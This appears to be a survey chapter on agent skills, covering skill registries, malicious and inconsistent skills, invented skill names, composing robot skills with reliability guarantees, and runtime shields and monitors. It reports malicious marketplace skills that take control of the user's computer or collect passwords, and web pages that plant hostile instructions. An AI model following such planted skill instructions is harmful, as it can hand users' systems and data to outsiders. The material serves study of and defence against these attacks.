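An orchestrator can load a skill instead of delegating to another agent. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent finds a skill called "restock-cupboard", described as "orders missing medicines from the approved supplier". The agent chooses the skill because of that description, but the skill's instructions and code determine what ends up in the cupboard.

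A skill for a language-model agent is usually a folder. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by written instructions, and may also hold scripts and reference material. The agent first loads only the headers of the available skills. It reads a skill's full instructions after choosing it and runs the scripts when it needs them, so it can have thousands of skills without filling its context window. The scripts run with the agent's own permissions, so a badly chosen skill can do as much damage as the agent itself could.

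### How often the contents differ from the description

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public registry, as of 25 June 2026. Two reviewers compared what each skill was supposed to do with what its contents did, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one mismatch in 259 skills, or 52%. The table shows the types of mismatch in these skills and in 133 packages from a security test set, with a hospital example of each.

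| Mismatch | Number | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Described but missing | 218 | Nothing in the skill checks for recalled medicines, though the description includes this check |
| Described one way, done another | 183 | The description gives a default order of one week's supply, and the script orders a month's |
| Done but not described | 41 | The script also sends the order to an outside address |

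The third type is the rarest, at 9% of mismatches, but an agent that has read only the description cannot account for it.

Meng and colleagues also built an automatic detector. It caught 87% of the ClawHub skills that had a mismatch, and 87% of the skills it flagged had one. It found only 56% of the individual mismatches, so an engineer could use it to decide which skills to read but would still have to read them to look for the rest.

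A second survey used a broader definition of inconsistency and found a higher rate. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also counted contradictions between two documents in the same skill and conflicts with the software it runs on. They confirmed at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub. The rate was 59% for skills made only of text and 86% for those with scripts or other files. Their tool left out undocumented behaviour by default because it is usually harmless. So the 67.4% mostly reflects contradictions and failures to do what was described, and gives little idea of how many skills do things they don't describe.

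### What a flawed skill does to the agent's work

Fan and colleagues then tested whether the flaws matter in practice. They built 49 tasks whose most direct solution ran into a known flaw, and gave each agent no skill, the original skill, or a copy with only that flaw repaired. Scores are the average share of automatic checks that the agent's work passed. The last column gives the share of runs in which the flaw reached the finished work and made it fail a check that the repaired version passed.

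| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Flaw reached the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 74% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50% | 71% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 87% | 89% | 12% |

Even the flawed skills were much better than no skill. The models read the skill in 97% of runs and differed mainly in what they did afterward. DeepSeek ran into the flaw and still passed the relevant checks in 56% of the runs where it read the skill, about twice as often as the others.

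A planner compensates in the same way when it retries a weak grasp until it works. An engineer who tested a flawed skill only with DeepSeek would have little reason to repair it, and the flaw would do more damage when a weaker model used the skill. Missing features were the most common cause, accounting for 41 of the 97 failures that Fan and colleagues traced to a flaw. When the instructions and the code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases, probably because a contradiction is easier to notice than a missing feature.

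### Careless skills and malicious ones

The most widely cited figure on unsafe skills, that 26.1% contain at least one vulnerability, comes from a survey by Liu and colleagues. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, then removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared. Their scanner flagged 8,126 of the remaining 31,132.

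"Vulnerability" here includes some ordinary bad habits. The table sorts the flagged skills by their most serious problem.

| Severity | Example | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not fixing the version of other software the skill needs | 3,985 | 12.8% |
| Medium | Sending data to an outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| High | Collecting passwords or disguising code | 1,619 | 5.2% |

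To measure the scanner's errors, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner flagged 60 of them, including 8 that were not vulnerable, and missed 11 of the 63 that were. Half of the false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive files. The 26.1% figure still includes false alarms, but the misses roughly offset them, and correcting for both gives 26.5%. After allowing for the scanner's other uncertainties, the survey estimates that the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

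The researchers read the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of bad intent in 23. That doesn't support the survey's description of the whole high-severity group, 5.2% of skills, as likely malicious.

In a later study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether skills were malicious. They scanned 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and ran each of the 4,287 suspicious ones in an isolated computer stocked with fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills scanned. The marketplaces removed all 157. A single actor was behind 54% of the confirmed skills, so the rate could change a great deal with one publisher's activity.

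The 0.16% is a lower bound, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that looked harmless in the first scan. They also rechecked 413 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks, which would add about 80 to the total if the sample is typical. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired during the 60-second test. If all such skills were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%, though a dormant trigger alone is weak evidence of malice. A skill that the first survey flagged is still far more likely to be careless than malicious.

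In 115 of the 157 malicious skills, both reviewers found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public description. One skill presented as a calculator also gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Checking only the code would have missed most of the problems in these skills, because 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts.

### Recommending skills that don't exist

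An agent can also recommend a skill that doesn't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for a skill to 12 systems (four plain language models and eight agents) and looked up every recommended name in the registries and on GitHub. The share of names that didn't exist ranged from 6.5% to 62.0% across the systems, and averaged 36.0% for the plain models and 36.9% for the agents.

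These shares count each distinct name once, so they don't give the chance that a particular recommendation names a skill that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented ones once each. Ten of its 11 distinct names (91%) are invented, but only 10% of its recommendations are. The systems returned no recommendation for between 27% and 92% of requests. Claude Code, a programming agent, produced only 234 distinct names from all 15,000 requests, and 81 of them didn't exist.

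The problem was worse for questions from developer forums (43.1% on average) than for requests based on a real skill's description (29.4%). Searching the web didn't prevent it. A search for "file-system-operations" returns many relevant pages, but none shows that anyone has published a skill with that name.

Asking the same system again is also a poor check, because it can repeat the same invention. When Yuan and colleagues repeated requests ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented skill name 7.8 times on average. They published a harmless skill under one such name, and Claude Code recommended and installed it. The description behind that choice had existed only in the model's output, and whoever claimed the name first decided what the skill contained.

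Giving four open models a list of ten similar real skills cut the average share of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six.

### Skills that go out of date or don't fit the case

A skill can also become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose "restock-cupboard" orders 40 boxes by entering "40" in a form, then the supplier's website switches to counting in packs of ten. The website accepts the order and the agent reports success, but 400 boxes arrive. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that an agent can repair a skill after seeing it fail, but a stale skill may produce no error to show that it needs repair.

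In their survey, Fan and colleagues found that dead links, changed outside services and outdated software versions made up 9% of the inconsistencies they confirmed on GitHub. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) treats a skill as a set of assumptions about its environment and tests whether maintenance tools detect when one becomes false. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of change, including moved web addresses and new sign-in methods. It also includes changes that don't affect the skill, because a tool that raises an alarm at every software update is of little use.

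Agents also apply good skills to the wrong cases. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first told an agent to load every skill in a suitable set, then let it choose which to load, and finally added similar but unsuitable skills. Performance dropped substantially across the three settings, although the right skills were always available. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites a related finding that agents with large libraries fail partly because they select the wrong skill, not only because the library takes up memory.

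### Skills that agents write for themselves

Well-chosen skills help agents complete tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, and skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the benchmark excludes tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

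On three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task. The last column is derived from the reported changes.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills prepared by people | Agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

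Every agent did worse when it wrote its own skills. Li and colleagues found three reasons in the logs: some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed skills that were incorrect but confidently written. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which the drop was only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm depends on the set-up. These agents also wrote their skills from general knowledge before trying the task, rather than learning from experience.

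Skills learned from experience pose another problem because a successful run may include unsafe steps. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested ASI, a method that turns successful runs into reusable code, in *SKILLHARNESS*. On one benchmark of web tasks, its skills raised the task success rate from 17.5% to 21.3%. On another, which plants hostile instructions in web pages, they raised the share of successful attacks from 20.0% to 67.5%.

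### SkillHarness

Chen and colleagues' own system, SkillHarness, records when a skill works as well as what it does. It is for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each skill has a general goal and some reusable steps, along with three kinds of notes:

- A completion condition describes what the agent should observe when the skill has worked. For "restock-cupboard", this could be a confirmation number from the supplier.
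- A lesson records a past failure and any way the agent recovered. For example, searching by brand name may have brought up the wrong strength of a medicine.
- A risk guard is a condition that has to hold before the agent uses the steps, such as the pharmacist's approval being on file.

The guards define the states where the skill can start, and the completion condition defines when it stops. Options in reinforcement learning specify both, but an ordinary skill package leaves them for the model to decide. If a guard fails, the agent drops the stored steps and chooses its next action itself.

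The agent practises on tasks it sets for itself and updates its notes after each one. The researchers reviewed the learned skills against the benchmark's safety rules and found that 1 of SkillHarness's 46 was unsafe, compared with 12 of ASI's 16 and 17 of 39 from SkillWeaver, another learning method. The paper's headline reduction of 57.1% matches the percentage-point gap between SkillHarness's unsafe-skill rate and the average of the other two rates.

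The table compares an agent that had no skills with agents that learned from tasks they set themselves. The first two columns come from the web tasks, which have safety policies, and the third from the test with hostile instructions.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed within policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 15.3% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| SkillWeaver | 12.3% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
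| SkillHarness | 33.2% | 26.4% | 1.2% |

SkillHarness did best on all three measures, but it completed only a third of the tasks and broke a policy in about one in five of those it completed.

The notes seem to matter more than the reusable steps. Without the three kinds of notes, the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Without the reusable steps, the agent worked out each action from the general strategy, and neither the attack success rate nor task success changed on that benchmark.

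Chen and colleagues report several remaining failures. Some skills were too narrow to handle small changes in a screen, and others were so broad that they left out important conditions. Agents often checked the completion condition too early or too late, so some stopped before the work was done. The guards also depend on the agent's planner to notice a risk during practice and recognise it later. With one small model in control, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. SkillHarness writes a guard only for a risk that came up in practice, so an agent that had practised only on orders with a pharmacist's approval might have no guard against placing an order without that approval.

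## If every skill passes its own test, is the whole policy safe?

The whole policy usually isn't safe just because every skill passes its own test. In a test, a skill starts in conditions the tester chose, but during a delivery it starts wherever the previous skill stopped. Even when every hand-off goes well, the skills' small failure rates add up along the chain. Under strict conditions, separate tests can guarantee that the robot will probably reach its goal, but they don't rule out harm on the way.

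### How failure rates multiply

If the skills in a plan succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is the product of their success rates, as in the model of errors across a team.

| Success rate of each skill | 3 skills | 10 skills | 26 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 6% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 26% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 77% |

If each skill works 95 times out of 100, a robot that needs 26 of them in a row fails about three times in four. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, includes a pie-freezing task with a reference plan of that length.

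These figures can be too pessimistic, because a high-level policy that retries failed skills does better. They can also be far too optimistic, because a skill can succeed and still leave the robot somewhere the next skill can't start.

### Skills that work alone and fail in a chain

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured the difference on BEHAVIOR-1K. They trained a set of skills based on π0.5 and tested each one from a clean start, a snapshot of a human demonstration at the moment the skill should begin. A vision-language model judged success, and people reviewed its verdicts. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 tests, or 87%. Picking things up succeeded in 28 of 29 tests, opening doors in all 7, and closing doors, the weakest skill, in 4 of 6.

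Then an agent chained the same skills together in the same scenes. Almost none of its 30 runs across ten tasks passed the simulator's test for the finished task, and the average run completed 19.5% of its reference plan. If every skill worked 87% of the time and nothing else went wrong, a run would get through about 44% of a 12-skill plan before its first failure. The three tasks with plans of that length averaged 22%, 8% and 0%, even though the agent could retry and replan. This comparison is rough, because there were few tests and one person scored the progress without giving credit for alternative plans. But the compounding of individual skill failures probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

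Rui and colleagues describe how a skill can succeed but leave the next one unable to proceed. A navigation skill that counts as finished once a can is in view may stop too far away for the gripper to reach it. Opening a door may push the next object out of the camera's view. In both cases the high-level policy correctly receives "done", the same report it would get after a good hand-off, so the failure stays hidden until the next skill gets stuck.

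A stricter check at the hand-off helped a little. When Rui and colleagues required the target to be within arm's reach, the check exposed 12 more cases where the robot wasn't ready and prompted 25 more attempts to move closer. It also allowed the robot to turn on a radio, a task it had previously failed. Most of the remaining failures came from skills that started in an unfamiliar state and ran out of time without making progress. Even when a checker detects such a state, a skill still has to handle it. Rui and colleagues suspect that more clean demonstrations wouldn't close the gap, since the skills already do well from clean starts, but they haven't tested this.

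Other robot systems also try to repair the interface between skills. According to *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026), the usual learned robot skill has an exit condition but no entry condition, so "a subtask can succeed in a form its successor cannot use". Its system explores each subtask separately, keeps a written memory of what worked, and combines these solutions to perform long tasks. The paper reports a 37.7% improvement in task success over the best earlier method on the RoboMemArena benchmark.

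*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts a cover off a block and later has to put the cover back. Because no plan written in advance could specify where the robot will drop the cover, the paper's system locates the relevant objects again at the start of each subtask. A separately trained evaluator decides when a subtask is complete, and the system then discards the current skill's remaining movements.

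### Training a skill to finish where the next one starts

An older remedy is to train each skill further on the states in which the previous skill ends. But a skill that can start from more states tends to end in more states too, so the range that each later skill has to handle can keep growing. In furniture assembly, a robot that attaches one table leg can knock the other legs across the workspace, and training can't prepare a later skill for every place they might land.

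Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, also train the earlier skill to leave the workspace tidy. They first train each skill separately, using demonstrations and a reward for the subtask. For each skill they then train a classifier, D, that learns to tell apart two groups of states. It should output 1 for states from which that skill went on to succeed and 0 for states in which the previous skill has been ending. The previous skill gets a bonus for ending in states that the next skill's classifier scores highly:

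reward = λ₁ · (subtask reward) + λ₂ · (similarity to demonstrations) + λ₃ · D_next(end state)

The weights λ balance the terms, and the last term applies only if the skill finished its own subtask. The training program updates the skills and classifiers in turn, because changing one skill's end states changes the next skill's starting states.

On two simulated assembly tasks, Lee and colleagues compared this method with one that only widens the range of starting states. The success rate rose from 59% to 87% for a table and from 0% to 56% for a chair. These large gains support the diagnosis that the end states were the problem, though the method still failed on the chair almost half the time.

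The bonus works like Dietterich's pseudo-reward, except that the program learns it from experience. It also makes a skill's training depend on the next skill, so an engineer who inserts a new skill into the chain may have to retrain the one before it.

### Recovering from a bad hand-off

A robot can also learn what to do when no skill can start. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer, 2022) studies a robot arm that opens a door with three skills: grasping the handle, rotating it and pulling. The skills are reliable when the robot knows exactly where the handle is, so the researchers added random errors to the handle's position, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction.

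The researchers learned each skill's entry condition by working backwards from the goal. "Pull" can start wherever pulling opens the door, "rotate" can start wherever rotating leads to a state from which "pull" can start, and so on. A state that satisfies none of the entry conditions is a failure state. They ran the skills 1,000 times with wrong handle positions, collected 1,400 failure states and sorted them into six types. They then trained recovery skills to return the robot to a state from which it could continue.

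| Strategy in simulation | Doors opened |
|---|---|
| Run all three skills without checking | 71.0% |
| Check, but have no recovery | 64.4% |
| Retry | 66.9% |
| Go back to the start | 73.6% |
| Go back one step | 75.5% |
| Use the learned recoveries | 92.4% |

Retrying barely helped, probably because many failures had already changed the situation. A gripper slipping off the handle needs a different movement, because repeating the old one can make the grip worse.

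On a real robot, the learned recoveries raised success from 15 to 18 out of 20 with the handle used in training, from 27 to 34 out of 40 with four other handles, and from 3 to 5 out of 10 on a full-sized door. These samples are small, and the tests gave the robot the exact handle position after its first skill, which a robot on a ward wouldn't have.

Chaining skills lowers the success rate less when the agent can recover from failures. If each of three skills works 90% of the time and the agent recovers from 80% of the failures, each stage succeeds 98% of the time and the chain succeeds 94% of the time instead of 73%. But recovery doesn't undo damage, such as the medicine lost when a robot drops a vial.

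### When good parts do make a good whole

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give conditions under which an engineer can test skills separately and still guarantee something about the whole task. They define a skill by four things: a set of entry conditions I, a set of exit conditions F, a time limit T and a sub-policy. This is close to an option, except that the exit conditions include only success, and running out of time counts as failure. The skill meets its requirement p if

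Pr(reach F within T steps, starting from s) ≥ p for every state s in I

A good average over the entry states is not enough, because the inequality has to hold for the worst of them.

The skills also have to fit together. Neary and colleagues call a collection of skills composable if, for every pair of skills i and j, one of these holds:

Fᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ or Fᵢ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅

The rule is that skill j can start from all of skill i's exit states or from none of them. Suppose "fetch" ends at the pharmacy door with the robot facing either way, but "cross the ward" can start only if the robot faces the ward. This breaks the rule because only some exits of "fetch" work. An engineer could widen the entry conditions of "cross the ward", or change "fetch" so that it finishes only when the robot faces the ward. Once the rule holds, the success report from "fetch", "medicine on board", is enough for the high level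 to determine whether the next skill can start.

The next step is to build a simplified model of the whole system for the high level to plan with. This model merges all states in which the same skills can start, and adds a goal state and a failure state. Choosing skill c leads to that skill's exit with probability p_c and to the failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The real chance of success depends on the entry state, so using a single number is a simplification, but it is safe if p_c is no higher than the lowest chance of success from any entry state.

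Theorem 1 connects the model to the real environment. If every skill meets its requirement, then for any high-level policy,

Pr(the real system reaches the goal) ≥ Pr(the model reaches the goal)

The proof considers one route through the model at a time. Suppose the real robot completes the first few skills on a route with at least the probability that the model gives. It is then in one of the next skill's entry states, and that skill succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of them. The inequality therefore holds after one more skill and, by induction, for the whole route. Different routes are mutually exclusive, so adding up their probabilities gives the theorem.

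The proof holds even if the skills don't fail independently, because the requirement covers any state in which the robot starts the next skill, whatever happened earlier. But the state has to include everything that affects success. If a weak battery makes both "fetch" and "cross the ward" more likely to fail, engineers have to test the skills with a weak battery or exclude it from the entry conditions.

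### Dividing a 0.95 requirement

Suppose the hospital wants deliveries to succeed with probability 0.95. If the three skills are equally reliable, each must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/3), or about 0.983, so each can fail only about 1.7% of the time.

An equal division may ask too much of a difficult skill and too little of an easy one. Neary and colleagues have a program find the least demanding set of requirements:

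minimise the sum of all p_c, so that the model reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95

The program chooses the route at the same time, and skills off the route need no training. After a round of training, it updates the model with each skill's measured success rate. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the program can't require a higher success rate than the skill has reached, so it looks for another division or another route. If "hand over" reaches only 0.97, the other two skills each need about 0.99. If it reaches only 0.94, no division works, and the engineer has to change the skill, the route or the target.

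### The labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth with 12 skills, each for crossing one room in one direction. The agent has to get from one corner to another with probability 0.95. Its actions go wrong 10% of the time, and touching lava ends the run as a failure.

The program first chose the shortest route, which goes straight down through the rooms with lava and needs four skills. The skill for the upper lava room had to reach a success rate of about 0.97. It had reached 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps, because a random slip near lava is hard to avoid. The program then switched to a detour that uses five other skills and required 0.99 from each, which multiplies out to about 0.951 (0.99⁵). Once those skills were trained, the measured success rate of the whole system rose above 0.95. The model's predictions closely matched the measurements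 throughout training.

The program made the same switch when the agent saw only camera images. This time the lava skill reached 0.94 and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, so a gap of four percentage points was enough to change the plan. The program also switched in a physics simulation where the system rolls a ball through the rooms.

Another experiment shows the benefit of testing parts. Neary and colleagues arranged six rooms into four different labyrinths and trained the system on each in turn. Before the ball had moved in the fourth labyrinth, the system already had every skill it needed, and the model predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement.

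The labyrinth is a favourable case. The designers supplied the entry and exit conditions, the rooms don't change, and lava is the only danger. A flat agent needed about 30 million training steps in the first version, compared with fewer than two million for the skills. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the flat agent didn't get the entry and exit conditions.

### How many trials does a guarantee take?

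The theorem is about true success rates, which engineers can only estimate. If a skill's true success rate is below p, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is below pⁿ. To certify the skill with an error risk of α, an engineer therefore needs

n ≥ ln α / ln p

independent trials without a single failure. With α = 0.05, this gives 95% confidence. Certifying several skills jointly means dividing the 5% among them.

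| Skills in series | Needed from each for 0.95 overall | Trials to certify one skill | Trials per skill to certify all jointly | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 176 | 240 | 720 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 585 | 1,033 | 10,330 |

Testing the whole delivery takes fewer runs. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is less than 0.05, an engineer needs only 59 complete deliveries without a failure, which is 177 runs of individual skills. The 720 separate trials are worthwhile if the hospital reuses the skills, because testing each new task as a whole takes another 177 skill runs. By the fifth task built from the same three skills, certifying the skills separately takes fewer runs in total.

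Requiring a perfect record is harsh. A skill with a true success rate of 0.99 exceeds the required 0.983, but has only a 17% chance of completing 176 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed from 176 to 278.

Neary and colleagues used 300 trials for each estimate in the first labyrinth. If a skill succeeds in 297 of them, its measured rate is 0.99, but the 95% lower confidence bound on its true rate is only about 0.974. Five skills at 0.974 give 0.88 overall, well short of the target. Even 300 successes out of 300 would barely show that a skill's true rate is at least 0.99 at the same confidence level. The program also re-estimates its skills during training and stops once the prediction passes 0.95, so it is more likely to stop on a lucky estimate. A fresh set of trials after training would avoid that bias.

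Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier version of the work, suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to get a range for the true rate. At 95% confidence it gives

true rate ≥ measured rate − √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 300 trials, the subtracted margin is about seven percentage points. The inequality works for any success rate, but for very reliable skills it requires many more trials than necessary. Certifying a success rate of 0.983 this way would take about 5,200 trials without a failure, instead of 176.

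### The worst entry state

All these numbers are based on trials that start from the skill's worst entry state. In practice engineers don't know which state that is, so they start each trial from a random one. Suppose "cross the ward" has 100 entry states and always succeeds except from one, a spot beside a cupboard where the robot catches its tray. The average success rate is then 0.99, which is above 0.983. There is a 17% chance that none of 176 trials starts from the bad spot, and if one does, engineers may mistake the failure for bad luck.

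The theorem uses a skill's worst-case success rate, which is zero for "cross the ward". This strictness is justified because the high level starts each skill where the previous one stopped, not from a random state. If an update to "fetch" makes the robot stop beside the cupboard every time, every delivery fails, even though "cross the ward" hasn't changed and still passes its random test 99% of the time.

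Testing all 100 entry states separately, at a joint confidence of 95%, would take 445 trials each, or 44,500 for one skill. This is impossible in the rolling-ball labyrinth, where a skill has infinitely many entry states because it can start anywhere within half a metre of a given point, at any speed up to half a metre per second. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling gives only a rough estimate of the worst case. A better estimate would require further knowledge, such as a proof that nearby states have similar success rates.

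Some compromises require less work. An engineer can narrow the entry conditions and add a runtime check to prevent the skill from starting outside them. Trials can also start from the states in which "fetch" leaves the robot. This measures the right success rate for that chain, but the certificate is no longer valid once somebody retrains "fetch". An adversary like the one in minimax regret training could also search for bad entry states, though failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

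### Contracts for teams

A hospital delivery may need several robots, such as one to hold a lift door while another drives in. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the method to such teams. An assume/guarantee contract states what an agent may rely on and what it must achieve. The robot driving into the lift may assume that the door is open, and must have at least a stated probability of getting inside within a time limit.

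The team's task is written as an automaton, a diagram of the events that must happen and the orders in which they can happen. The method splits it into one small automaton per event, which records only whether that event may be needed later, is due now or is no longer needed. Klukas and Neary prove that the small automata together reproduce the original exactly, provided the original has a single end point that the team can reach from every other point. A robot can then keep track of its own part without following the whole plan.

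A contract lists the events it covers, the automaton that tracks them, a time limit and a required success probability for each event, and the rule for choosing the next event. As in the single-agent theorem, the success probability must hold from the worst entry state. If two components satisfy contracts for different events, and the same agents can carry out both, together they satisfy the combined contract. The proof is short because each requirement concerns only one event. For the same reason, an engineer can replace one robot with another that meets the same contract without reconsidering the rest of the team's task.

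The main example is a maze in which a chess knight, king and rook hold down pressure plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. On the first route, the king's success rate was 0.01 for pressing one plate and 0.55 for reaching the throne, while the contracts required at least 0.97. The program switched to another route and gave several jobs to other pieces. The resulting team completed the maze, but the only evidence is a single recorded run.

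Klukas and Neary also tested five trained teams on each of three benchmarks. In two of them, agents press buttons to open the way for each other, and in the third, two cooks share a kitchen. Every team succeeded in all 50 of its final tests, which supports a true success rate of at least about 94% for each team at 95% confidence. Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified lower bounds on the worst case.

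The assumptions are more restrictive than the results suggest. Only one event can be in progress at a time, and agents that aren't working on it must not interfere with those that are. This holds in the chess maze because pieces can share a square, so a parked piece never blocks another. Hospital robots can't occupy the same spot, so a parked robot could block another in a corridor. Someone also has to supply the automaton and a reliable way to recognise each event. The agents working on an event report whether it has happened, and if they wrongly report that it has, the automaton moves on anyway.

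Klukas and Neary cite earlier work that applied assume/guarantee contracts to multi-agent systems, dynamical systems, and reinforcement learning. To their knowledge, none of the reinforcement learning versions kept the full set of rules for combining contracts.

### Reaching the goal without doing harm

A guarantee of 0.95 allows one delivery in 20 to fail and doesn't limit how badly it fails. In a hospital with 200 deliveries a day, that allows ten failures a day, and the guarantee holds whether each is a late arrival or an injured patient. It also doesn't rule out harm during successful deliveries, because a robot that clips a drip stand and still reaches the bed has met its exit condition.

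In the labyrinth, the guarantee does cover lava, because touching it counts as failure. Designers can treat other hazards the same way once they have named them, for example by changing the goal from "reach the bed" to "reach the bed without touching a patient". Neary and colleagues note that such goals can express quite complicated rules if the state also records progress through the rule. But injuries need a far stricter limit than delays. To show with 95% confidence that the robot injures someone on at most one delivery in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 deliveries without an injury, which would take over four years at 200 a day.

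The theorem also assumes that one skill runs at a time in an environment that follows the same rules as the tests. A second robot in the ward changes those rules, and so does an arm skill that reaches for a cup while the driving skill is still braking. Even if each skill passed hundreds of trials alone, the two may cause a collision when they run together. Contracts can cover such a combination only if someone has tested it as its own component, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of skills.

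Running more trials also cannot correct a wrong exit condition. In the experiment by Rui and colleagues, a robot could complete the reference plan for turning on the radio without the simulator registering the radio as on. If "hand over" counts as complete when the tray is empty, a robot that tips the medicine onto the floor could pass all 240 trials. Its certificate would be valid, but the high level could rely only on the tray being empty after each delivery.

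## Which failures can be caught while the policy runs?

Engineers can't test a skill from every state in which it might start, but a runtime monitor, a separate check that observes the policy as it works, only has to check the delivery in progress. It can use details that never reach the high level, such as camera images, bumper forces or the activity inside a neural network. It prevents harm only if a warning sign appears early enough and the robot has a safe way to respond. A monitor can watch single actions, skills, plans, long sequences of work or the network itself, and this choice affects which failures it can detect.

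### Checking each action

A shield is a runtime check that blocks or replaces an action predicted to break a safety rule. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, puts one between a learned policy and a simulated power grid. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects the action if

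max over lines ℓ of ρ_ℓ(f(s, a)) > 1

where f(s, a) is the predicted next state and ρ_ℓ is the load on line ℓ as a fraction of its thermal limit.

Malik tested three controllers on a small grid with a forced line outage. An episode ended after 200 steps or when the grid failed. The table gives averages over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
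| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the peak load still averaged 14% above the limit. A likely reason is that the outage itself overloads some lines. If every available action, including doing nothing, leaves a line overloaded, the shield has nothing safe to substitute. The hierarchical controller did best, but its shield blocked only one action in every four episodes, so its performance is probably due mostly to the policy.

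On a much larger grid that the policies had not trained on, all four versions survived the full 200 steps, including the flat policy with no shield, so that test can't show whether the shield prevents collapse. The paper is also a rough draft, and it describes the shield inconsistently. In one place the shield replaces a blocked action with the nearest safe one, and in another it replaces the blocked action with no action.

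Looking only one step ahead can be too late. Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 metre per second, needs half a metre to stop, and chooses an action ten times a second. When it is 30 cm from a bed, a one-step shield predicts that it will still be 20 cm away after the next action, and allows the action. The collision is already unavoidable. A better shield keeps the robot inside a set of harmless states C with the property that

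for every state s in C, some action a leads to a state f(s, a) in C

The robot then always has a safe action available, provided it starts in C and the predictions are right. Finding such a set is hard in a ward where people walk about. Malik gives slow-building overloads as a reason to look several steps ahead, and notes that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator. The option-level safety estimates of Ascari and colleagues extend further, to the end of the option.

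A shield can also hide a failure. If it blocks 20 dangerous turns during one crossing and the report contains only "arrived", the high-level policy gets no signal to stop using the skill. Malik treats frequent blocks as a sign that the policy fits the constraints poorly, but this is useful only if someone sees the count.

### Interrupting a skill

Under the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues, an agent drops an option when choosing again has a higher value than continuing. This never lowers the expected return if the agent knows the true values, but a real agent has only estimates, often the same ones that led it to choose the option.

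Suppose "hand over" has learned to go to the desk, but today the nurse is at the far end of the room. The agent estimates a value of 0.9 for continuing to the desk and 0.6 for searching the ward, when the true values are 0 and 0.7. The agent continues to the desk because the check uses the same wrong estimates that led to the bad choice.

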